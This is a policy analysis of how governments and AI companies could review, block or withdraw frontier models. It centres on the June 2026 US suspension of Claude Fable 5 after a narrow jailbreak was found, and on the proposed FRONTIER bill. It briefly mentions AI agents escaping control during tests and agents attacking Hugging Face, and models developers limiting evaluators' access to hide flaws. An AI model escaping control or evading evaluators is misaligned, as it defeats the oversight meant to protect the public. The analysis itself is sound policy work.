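The government finalised the voluntary framework in August but still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, objected that large companies had seen the rules while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. Knowing what the testers look for lets large companies prepare in ways their smaller rivals can't.

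Signatories of the voluntary White House Accord have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### China approves services before release

Unlike the American order, Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require a company to pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. This is formally a filing rather than a licence. In practice, officials of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can test the service and hold up its registration, so it works much like an approval. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

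The company can do the assessment itself or hire a third party. A 2024 technical standard requires the assessor to put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of the questions it should answer. Few Western proposals for safety thresholds include a limit on unnecessary refusals like this 5% cap.

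A third-party assessor in China has no veto. A service can't lawfully open to the public until it has registered, and a bad assessment makes registration unlikely, but the regulator decides. The regulator can also order a company to suspend a service later.

The Chinese system shows that a state can review hundreds of AI services before release without halting the industry. It is weaker evidence about frontier risks, because the tests focus on what a chatbot says, including whether it respects "core socialist values". That is much easier to check than whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The rules also exempt research and internal use that doesn't serve the public, so they wouldn't cover agents that escape during a company's own tests.

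### How Claude Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour.

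Researchers at Amazon then found a narrow one. Their prompts got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited by S&P Global (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, wouldn't confirm or deny this to Congress. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department and pointed to CAISI.

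#### The order

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required a government licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model. It threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no reason, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, so it restricted internal use as well as release. It didn't mention American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that day. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence. It supported a government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent statutory process "grounded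 in technical facts".

#### The legal basis

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell one company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Kessler told Congress that these letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

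Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two problems with using one here. The regulation Commerce cited covers military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet the order applied to every foreign national. It also isn't clear that letting someone use a hosted model exports anything, because the user receives answers but never the weights or the code. Commerce has previously treated cloud computing as a service that these rules don't cover.

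Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review doubts that this would be enough, because software can also be reverse engineered with effort, yet the rule on foreign nationals inside the country still excludes the machine-readable form of a program. On 23 June, the company Legion Legaltech sued over the order. Commerce lifted the order a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a court to settle the question.

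#### The evidence

Anthropic later tested whether the Amazon finding was specific to Fable. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. If that is right, taking Fable offline did almost nothing to hinder attackers.

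Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but other researchers with the Amazon report could check it, because most of the models it names were on the market. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government hasn't published an analysis showing otherwise. It may have had classified reasons for the order, but on the public evidence it looks like a false alarm.

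Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be to justify a recall. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the third, because it essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. A scale like this would have given the two sides specific criteria to argue about on 12 June.

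#### How it ended

Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other officials, who said they would lift the restrictions once the company had dealt with their security concerns, according to Fortune (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, when Commerce let a list of approved organisations use it again on 26 June. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for these trusted partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

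The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

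Withdrawal produced a fix, along with commitments that the government might not have obtained otherwise. But Anthropic could have trained the classifier while Fable stayed online, or switched off only its cybersecurity functions. Although the order made the company act quickly, it also stopped every other use of the model.

### Does the US government already have a veto?

The events of June led the think tank Third Way to make the strong claim that the government already has "a standing veto over which models reach the market". In *Check Before Launch*, its memo in favour of mandatory testing, Sexton (2026) says that creating this veto isn't his aim, because it "is already the status quo".

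In late June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI said it would have preferred a different rollout, but it complied. It began with 20 partners, and its chief executive told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

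CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that it would release the model to the public two days later. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, but a White House official said that "No such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Yet a week earlier Lutnick had announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports.

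OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but the threat behind it made it hard to refuse. The government had just shut down a rival's best model with one letter, and Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route.

Sexton is right that the government can stop a release in practice, but "standing veto" overstates its power. Developers don't have to submit their models, so officials may learn about a danger only after launch, as they did with Fable. The export rules concern foreign users, so a company that could verify its customers' nationality might have kept serving Americans throughout. The legal theory is also doubtful, and a developer willing to spend months in court might defeat it.

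No published rule specifies what evidence is enough for a stop, how long it can last or who hears an appeal. Sexton himself objects to much of this, and asks whether officials would have treated a jailbreak of OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 the same way. The government can use its power ad hoc when it is worried enough. Companies can't predict when it will do so, and the public can't count on it to catch a dangerous model.

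The organisations that tested Fable before launch had no formal part in the decision to withdraw it. The process that led to the withdrawal began with a finding from Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models and has invested in the company. The finding worked like a referral, but no law gave Amazon the right to make one or required anyone to check its claim before acting on it.

### What withdrawal achieves

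Fable was easy to withdraw. Anthropic ran it on computers it controlled or could cut off, so ending access took hours. One programmer logged a last successful request and then got an error message, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. The model was only three days old, so few customers probably depended on it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Even so, the withdrawal affected people who had no dealings with Anthropic. Vercel, which gives software developers access to many companies' models, had to suspend Fable for all its users and couldn't tell them if or when it would return. The withdrawal also weakened the cyber defences of American allies, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Withdrawing a model that finds software flaws can leave some systems less safe, because the people who fix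 those flaws lose its help.

Customers come to depend more on a model the longer they use it. After a year, a hospital or bank might have tested its software with one particular model and trained staff around it. A replacement may behave differently, so the customer would have to test everything again. A regulator will be more reluctant to withdraw such a model, and the developer will have a stronger case for delay. This is a reason to decide before release whether to block a model, because stopping it is least disruptive then. If a model has to be withdrawn after release, customers could keep a second model ready, and regulators could switch off single functions where that would be enough.

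Italy provides some evidence of what users do when a popular service disappears. In March 2023 its data-protection authority used EU privacy law to halt ChatGPT's processing of Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by around half in the first two business days and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose. People can get around a block in one country because the service still runs elsewhere. A worldwide shutdown like Fable's prevents this, though users can still switch to a rival model.

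#### Published weights

Withdrawing a model's published weights does not stop people from using copies they have already downloaded. In August 2024, Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from Hugging Face, but other users put the model back online from their own copies.

A regulator can still order the developer and the large hosting sites to stop distributing the files, which makes the model harder for casual users to find. It can also forbid companies to sell services based on the model. These steps reduce accidental harm and careless use, but they do little against a determined attacker, who needs only one copy.

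The EU's power to recall a model covers open models with systemic risk, but a request under Article 93 goes to the model's provider, not to the people who hold copies. American export law has a similar gap. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving a foreigner access to a model's weights would probably count as releasing technology, so the law is clearer here than it is for a hosted service. But the same rules exempt software that has been widely disseminated, so once the weights are public, the government may lose both its legal authority and its practical ability to stop their spread.

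#### Models made from the withdrawn one

Models derived from a withdrawn model can also remain in use. A developer or customer can fine-tune a model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. The original developer can switch off a fine-tuned version that runs on its own service, but a version made from published weights is a separate file that may have a different name and an owner in another country.

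EU law is hard to apply to such versions. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning usually needs far less, so the person who did it would have none of a model provider's duties, and an order to the original developer wouldn't bind them.

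Even when a developer switches off a hosted model, others can still use distillation to train a copy on answers the model has already given. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford trained a small model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples that they had generated with one of OpenAI's models. The project cost less than $600. They took their public demonstration down about a week later, partly because the model made things up, but the data and the training code remained available. Distilled models are usually weaker than the original, and three days of public access gave little time to copy Fable on a large scale. A model that has been on sale for a year will have produced far more answers that can be used for distillation.

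| | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping new users | Immediate | Partial, through hosting sites |
| Stopping existing users | Immediate | Not possible for private copies |
| Removing one function | Possible, with a new safeguard | Users can keep the old version |
| Fine-tuned versions | Developer can switch off those it hosts | Remain in use |
| Distilled copies | Remain in use | Remain in use |
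| Restoring the model after a false alarm | About a day for Fable | Private copies never stopped working |

The last row shows an advantage of hosted models. If a regulator wrongly stops one, it can admit the mistake and the developer can turn the model back on. With published weights, a regulator that waits for better evidence may no longer be able to withdraw the model.

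## How would proposed US laws turn an evaluator's finding into a stop order?

None of the main US proposals would give an outside evaluator a veto. The FRONTIER bill sets out the most detailed route from an evaluator's finding to a stop order. A licensed evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model. But a developer could release a new model before any evaluator had looked at it.

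Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026 as H.R. 9925. It was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and the House was about to leave until after the midterm elections, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

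### Which companies would need an evaluator

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Every company that trains one must publish a report on it. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years also needs a written safety framework and an annual audit of whether it follows that framework. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in AI spending must also hire an independent verification organization (IVO).

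A new under secretary at the Commerce Department would license IVOs, which are private bodies. An IVO would have a broader job than the auditor, judging whether the company's framework, management and safeguards are good enough, including for models used only internally. The company would have to give it unredacted documents and access to staff and systems on request. The company would choose its own IVO, but only from those the department has licensed as independent of the industry.

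The department has 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules, and companies then have a year from the first licence to hire an IVO. If the department used all 180 days and issued a licence the next day, no company would need an IVO until about 18 months after enactment. The Secretary's power to issue stop orders has no such delay.

### What counts as too dangerous

The IVO assesses whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

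Suppose a model would add $1 billion to the economy in a year and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a cyberattack that does $50 billion in damage. The expected damage is $50 million, so the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 20, the expected damage is $2.5 billion and the model fails. Current tests can show that a model broke into a simulated network in 4 of 20 attempts, but they can't establish whether the chance of such an attack is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 20. The IVO would also have to estimate the model's benefits, which takes very different skills from testing for danger.

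A stop order requires an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of harm above the bill's threshold of deaths, injuries or damage. The harm must come about in one of three ways:

- the model gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that isn't publicly available;
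- it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Read literally, the bill's definition of "imminent" excludes very little, because a risk can be present today even if the disaster is years away. A judge would probably expect the word to require more, but officials would apply the definition first, and the bill prevents courts from reviewing their initial order.

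An IVO must refer a model only if its mitigation is unacceptable and the risk is imminent, but the Secretary could stop a model for imminent risk alone, even if its benefits outweigh its dangers.

### What an IVO would have to do

An IVO sets its own reporting schedule but must report at least every six months. It sends each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't hold back a bad one. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the fixes are adequate. By day 30 the developer must send that opinion to the under secretary and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

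If an IVO concludes that new information undermines an earlier clean report, it must send a supplemental report within seven days, stating whether the problem threatens an imminent catastrophic risk. No evaluator has such a duty to retract an opinion under the agreements developers have published. Retraction wouldn't by itself take the model off the market, but it would give a signed warning to officials with the power to remove it.

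The law would require an IVO to make the referral, so the IVO wouldn't need the developer's consent. An evaluator working under OpenAI's published terms apparently would need OpenAI's consent to make one.

The bill treats an IVO's misses and false alarms differently. If models that an IVO verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, the department must revoke its licence, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer didn't make the recommended fix. After a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. But this immunity covers losses from a catastrophe, so it doesn't clearly protect an IVO from a developer that lost sales because of a mistaken referral. Courts might be reluctant to punish an IVO for a referral that the law required, but a small organisation could still worry about being sued by a company with billions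 in revenue. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the bill.

### From referral to order

The 72 hours start when the IVO determines that there is an imminent catastrophic risk, so an IVO that has an alarming result but isn't sure what it means has no deadline.

The Secretary doesn't have to act on a referral. The bill sets no deadline for a response and doesn't require the Secretary to explain a refusal. State attorneys general can sign up to receive copies of referrals, so those who do would still know about a warning the Secretary ignored. The Secretary can also act without a referral, and against frontier developers too small to need an IVO.

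An order would normally come in two stages. The Secretary could issue a provisional order after a "preliminary determination", without a technical assessment. The Secretary would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explained in writing that the danger left no time. A final order would require a written finding with its factual basis.

| Day | What happens |
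|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Latest date for a hearing decision, if the developer applied on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

A model could therefore be off the market for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a second finding. The preliminary determination would cover the first 45 days, and the first finding would cover the next 90. The bill doesn't limit the number of renewals, which last up to 90 days each, but each one needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

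A developer can shorten this maximum slightly by asking for a hearing early. The provisional order lapses seven days after the hearing decision, whichever side wins. If the developer applies on day 1 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, the decision comes on day 31 and the final order must follow by day 38, which reduces the maximum to 128 days.

These deadlines favour the developer if officials are slow. The Secretary can't issue a final order after the provisional one has lapsed, or while a hearing request is undecided. The Secretary also can't issue another provisional order on the same facts. If the department hasn't decided by day 45, the developer can put the model back on sale.

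Before making a finding, the Secretary must conduct a technical assessment using any relevant testing methods the department has published. If it has published none, no assessment is required, so the department could avoid an assessment by not publishing its methods.

#### Hearings and courts

The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary picks, conducts the hearing. The developer can see all the information behind the order, and the government must show that "adequate evidence" supports it. That is much better than the verbal evidence Anthropic complained about in June, but the developer would still appeal to the department that issued the order.

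Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one is issued, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. An order that lasted 45 days and then lapsed might therefore never come before a judge. Challenges to final orders go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within ten days of a lawsuit being filed. The order stays in force during the suit unless the court suspends it. The judge can overturn an order that is arbitrary or unlawful, but not merely because the judge would have weighed the evidence differently.

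If Commerce had used the bill's procedure in the Fable episode on 12 June and Anthropic had requested a hearing that evening, the Secretary could have taken until 12 July to decide, 12 days after the actual restrictions ended. An application to rescind the order would have been quicker, because the Secretary must answer one within 14 days. The bill also requires each order to state what would end it, which Lutnick's letter did not include.

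The bill's procedure would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over an order that bypassed this procedure. Officials could still claim that an export restriction had some other purpose, so a court might have to decide what their real reason was.

### What an order could cover

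An order could cover all or part of a model's development, release or internal use. Officials could restrict only the model's hacking functions, or allow it to run only with a particular safeguard. Few other proposals give officials this much control over a company's internal use of its models. Such an order could have applied to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, although officials would have had to argue that the agents posed a risk on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Large developers would also send the department a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

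By default, an order covers modified versions of the model, such as fine-tuned ones, and any later model trained substantially on the original's outputs. This would stop a company from evading an order by making a close copy under another name. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. It wouldn't bind a stranger who had downloaded the weights and fine-tuned them independently.

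Anyone who violates an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in about $110 million a day, so it might be willing to pay. Wilful violations can also bring up to ten years in prison, which executives would probably take more seriously.

A stop order also works only if the company can stop its model. Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to suspend or shut them down, WLRN reports. This ability would matter most for agents running on many computers at once.

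### New models wouldn't have to wait

Section 4 of the FRONTIER bill requires a developer to publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report must describe the company's own risk assessments and how much it used outsiders. Section 4 doesn't require an outside assessment, and Sections 5 and 8, which cover IVOs and stop orders, don't require one before release either. Large developers do need a current registration to operate, but that involves disclosing their owners and paying a fee.

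The under secretary can demand an extra assessment at any time, including after a significant change to a model. If officials knew a release was coming, the under secretary could demand the assessment beforehand. The developer could still release the model while the IVO was assessing it, unless the Secretary issued an order.

Suppose the evaluator in the invented release is an IVO and decides on day 8 that the risk is imminent and catastrophic. Its 72-hour deadline for sending a referral falls on day 11, when the company starts selling access. The IVO could meet that deadline and still send the referral after the model had gone on sale, and the Secretary might then have to give the company time to respond. If the IVO wanted three more weeks to build a harder network, the model would be in use throughout.

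Nothing guarantees that the IVO sees a model before the public does, so the bill's stop power would often work as a power to withdraw models after release. Continuous assessment is still one of the bill's better features, because an IVO that already knew the company well could act faster than an outsider with ten days' access.

### Criticism of the FRONTIER bill

Most of the published criticism concerns the Great American AI Act, a broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The July bill turned one part of that draft into legislation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

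Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The July text lets companies impose narrow security rules on IVOs and redact trade secrets from public reports. These provisions seem a reasonable answer, though no redaction rule can guarantee that secrets won't leak. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action defended IVOs and thought going without them would be riskier.

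J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen raised a more serious objection, that without federal staff to enforce it, the draft was "just words on paper". The objection still applies to the July bill, which provides fees to run the register of developers but sets no budget for the office that would license IVOs, read their reports and advise the Secretary. If that office had no technical staff, a referral could go unread or lead to an order that nobody had checked.

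The biggest fight was over state laws. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, which Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project called replacing "a state floor with a federal ceiling". The July bill's ban is narrower but has no end date. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in safety transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, the main subjects of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315. States could lose these rules many months before the first IVO started work.

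The sponsors present these choices as strengths. Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, credited researchers and civil society with improving the draft and called it a targeted bill with uniform standards, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Obernolte argued that the bill focuses on the largest developers and gives them clear rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Neither statement covers staffing or the period before IVOs exist.

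### Anthropic's framework would act on failed evaluations

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes that large developers hire at least one independent evaluator to review their risk reports and examine their models. The evaluator would publish its review and could include complaints about how the developer treated it.

A government agency could then act on any of four violations:

1. The company hasn't completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
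2. The evaluator wasn't independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access to do a proper job.
4. The company's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could fine the company or ban it from releasing further models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could restrict models already in use.

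Anthropic's framework is unusual in making it a violation to give evaluators too little time or access. A lack of time could itself justify action against the company, which would give companies a strong reason to bring evaluators in early. Under the FRONTIER bill, an evaluator that ran out of time to check an alarming result would be less likely to refer it.

Anthropic also suggests that the agency should perhaps be able to act only on one of the four violations, not on its own view of a model's risk. The government's power to act could then depend on an adverse evaluation, which would give the evaluator far more influence than an IVO has under the FRONTIER bill. A lenient evaluator could also protect a dangerous model, because if a qualified evaluator with enough time found no significant risk, the agency could act only if the company's own assessment found such a risk. Anthropic recognises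 that companies may look for lenient evaluators, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

Amodei called for a government power to block releases in his essay, but Anthropic's framework is less definite. In it, Anthropic presents this power as a range of options and says lawmakers could start with something lighter. Under one option, the agency would have to go to court for every remedy. Temporary restrictions would be possible in an emergency, but they would end after "a set period" unless a court upheld them. Anthropic doesn't say how long that period should be, or how large a risk must be to count as significant. The framework also doesn't require each release to wait for an evaluation. Risk reports would cover internal models that are substantially riskier than those on sale, but it isn't clear that the agency could stop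 a company from using them.

### OpenAI's blueprint would test every top model but block none

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would instead let CAISI recommend safeguards but not approve or block a release. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

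This would guarantee a government test scheduled before release, which the FRONTIER bill doesn't. In the invented case, the company would have to publish the "4 of 20" result and its reply. It could then start selling access on day 11 as planned.

The most detailed criticism comes from Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary that shares the blueprint's title, Khan (2026) argues that the proposal amounts to a well-funded government testing team plus a disclosure requirement. She thinks disclosure and later liability could work for most risks. They are weakest for catastrophes, because a lawsuit can't undo one.

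The deadline is another weakness. If three companies submitted models in the same month and CAISI could finish only two evaluations, the third company could release its model without one. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission, which is sensible because it would give testers more time without letting them hold a model indefinitely.

OpenAI argues that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise and shouldn't depend on "a single institutional gatekeeper". Khan accepts that keeping a government censor out of release decisions is a legitimate aim. But in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI also argues that federal testing should help prevent harm before it occurs. Under its blueprint, testing would do that only if the developer chose to act on the results.

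The blueprint does less about internal use. Independent assessors would periodically examine powerful internal models and how companies monitor them, and CAISI would receive their findings, but nobody outside a company could order it to stop.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the oldest of the four proposals, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), in September 2025. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the act would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days of enactment and fine companies that didn't comply at least $1 million a day.

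Accounts differ on what a developer would have to do before release. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that a model would have to meet the bill's safety criteria. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, mentions only that developers would submit information to the department first, and MeriTalk describes the requirement the same way.

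If a model has to pass, a bad test result blocks its release without anyone issuing an order. But if the developer only has to take part and hand over information, it could release a model that did badly. The sponsor's description, which is probably the safer guide, suggests the weaker requirement.

Hawley has since concentrated on liability. On 30 September 2026 he outlined a plan to make companies responsible for harm from agents they design recklessly, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He also opposed letting AI executives help write their industry's rules, an objection that applies to both companies' proposals.

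### The four proposals compared

| | FRONTIER bill | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's blueprint | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a stop | Imminent catastrophic risk, with or without an IVO's referral | Missing or poor evaluation, or a finding of significant risk | Nothing | Failure to submit information or, on Nextgov's account, to meet safety criteria |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | An agency, or a court at its request | Developer | Department of Energy |
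| Default rule | Release | Release, unless a ban is in force | Wait for CAISI until its deadline, then release | Wait until the developer meets the condition |
| How long a stop lasts | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | Until the company corrects the violation; emergency period not fixed | No stop | Until the developer meets the condition |
| Internal use | An order can suspend it | Risk reports cover some internal models; power to stop their use unclear | Periodic assessment only | Reported ban covers deployment |

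A stronger law could combine parts of these proposals. The pre-release test OpenAI proposes would fill the largest gap in the FRONTIER bill, and the bill's stop order would help enforce the test's result. Anthropic's proposed rule on time and access would discourage companies from rushing the evaluator.

### A possible Senate bill

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing another approach, which would let the Secretary of Commerce demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The negotiators were also debating what role federal courts should have if the government wanted to block a release. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override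 some state laws.

If the government had to go to court before it could block a model, a judge would examine the evidence before the company lost any sales. The FRONTIER bill provides for court review only after a final order. But going to court first could take longer, and an evaluator's report would have to persuade a judge with no technical background, probably while the company's experts disputed it.

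Any of these bills would also need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, which Reuters took as an indication that he wouldn't sign new AI rules.

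## How does the power to stop a release change what developers do?

A veto gives a developer much more to lose from an evaluator's finding, because the finding can stop a release. The developer can respond by making its model safer or by making it harder for the evaluator to find problems. It will tend to do whichever is easier. The effect of a veto therefore depends on who controls the evaluator's access, who picks the evaluator and which models need a review.

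The arguments about whether a veto changes what developers do are still mostly theoretical. No published agreement gives an outside evaluator a veto, so nobody outside the companies has seen a developer prepare for one. The closest real cases are from the summer of 2026, when the US government held up two companies' models.

### What a veto is meant to change

A developer loses little by testing late if the evaluator can only advise. In the invented release, the company used its model internally for six weeks and gave the evaluator ten days at the end. If the evaluator could stop the release for 30 days, that schedule would risk delaying the launch, so the company would do better to bring the evaluator in during the second week. The evaluator would then have time to build its harder network, and the engineers could fix the safeguard before the launch date.

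Companies would also plan their releases differently. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, relays advice that developers whose models might fail a safety test should have other projects ready for the computers a pause would leave idle, and should avoid promising release dates. A company that has announced a date has much more to lose from a stop, and more reason to argue with the evaluator.

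A veto could also help a company's own safety staff. An engineer who wants two more weeks to improve a safeguard could tell managers that the evaluator will probably find its weakness, and that fixing it now would cost the company less than a blocked launch.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a new model has a 20% chance of a serious flaw. Better safeguards would cost the developer 8 units and cut that chance to 5%. If there is a flaw, the evaluator has a 70% chance of finding it, and it never raises a false alarm. The developer can reduce the chance of detection to 30% by restricting the evaluator's access, for instance by letting it only send prompts and read answers. This restriction costs 2 units, mostly for staff time and dealing with awkward questions.

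A finding costs the developer 10 units in bad press and lost customers if the evaluator can only publish it, and 100 if it blocks the release. The developer's expected cost is whatever it spends plus the cost of a finding times its probability. With publication only, doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.20 × 0.7 × 10 = 1.4. With a veto, adding safeguards has an expected cost of 8 + 0.05 × 0.7 × 100 = 11.5.

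| What the developer does | Expected cost if a finding is published | Expected cost if a finding blocks the release |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.4 | 14 |
| Adds safeguards | 8.35 | 11.5 |
| Restricts access | 2.6 | 8 |
| Does both | 10.15 | 11.5 |

If the evaluator can only publish its findings, the developer does nothing. A veto gives the developer a strong reason to act, but it loses least by restricting the evaluator's access. The developer adds the safeguards only if that access is guaranteed, because it then has to choose between 14 and 11.5.

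The public cares more about how often a flawed model gets out:

| Rule | Developer's cheapest choice | Chance of releasing a flawed model | Chance that the evaluator blocks one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Do nothing | 20% | 0% |
| Veto, developer controls access | Restrict access | 14% | 6% |
| Veto, access guaranteed | Add safeguards | 1.5% | 3.5% |

Even with restricted access, the veto reduces flawed releases from 20% to 14%, because the evaluator still catches some. But the public knows less about the flawed models that are released. With publication, the evaluator finds and reports most of the flaws, and only 6% of releases have a flaw that nobody outside knows about, compared with 14% under a veto with restricted access. Customers might also trust those models more because the evaluator had the power to block them and let them through.

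#### Changing the numbers

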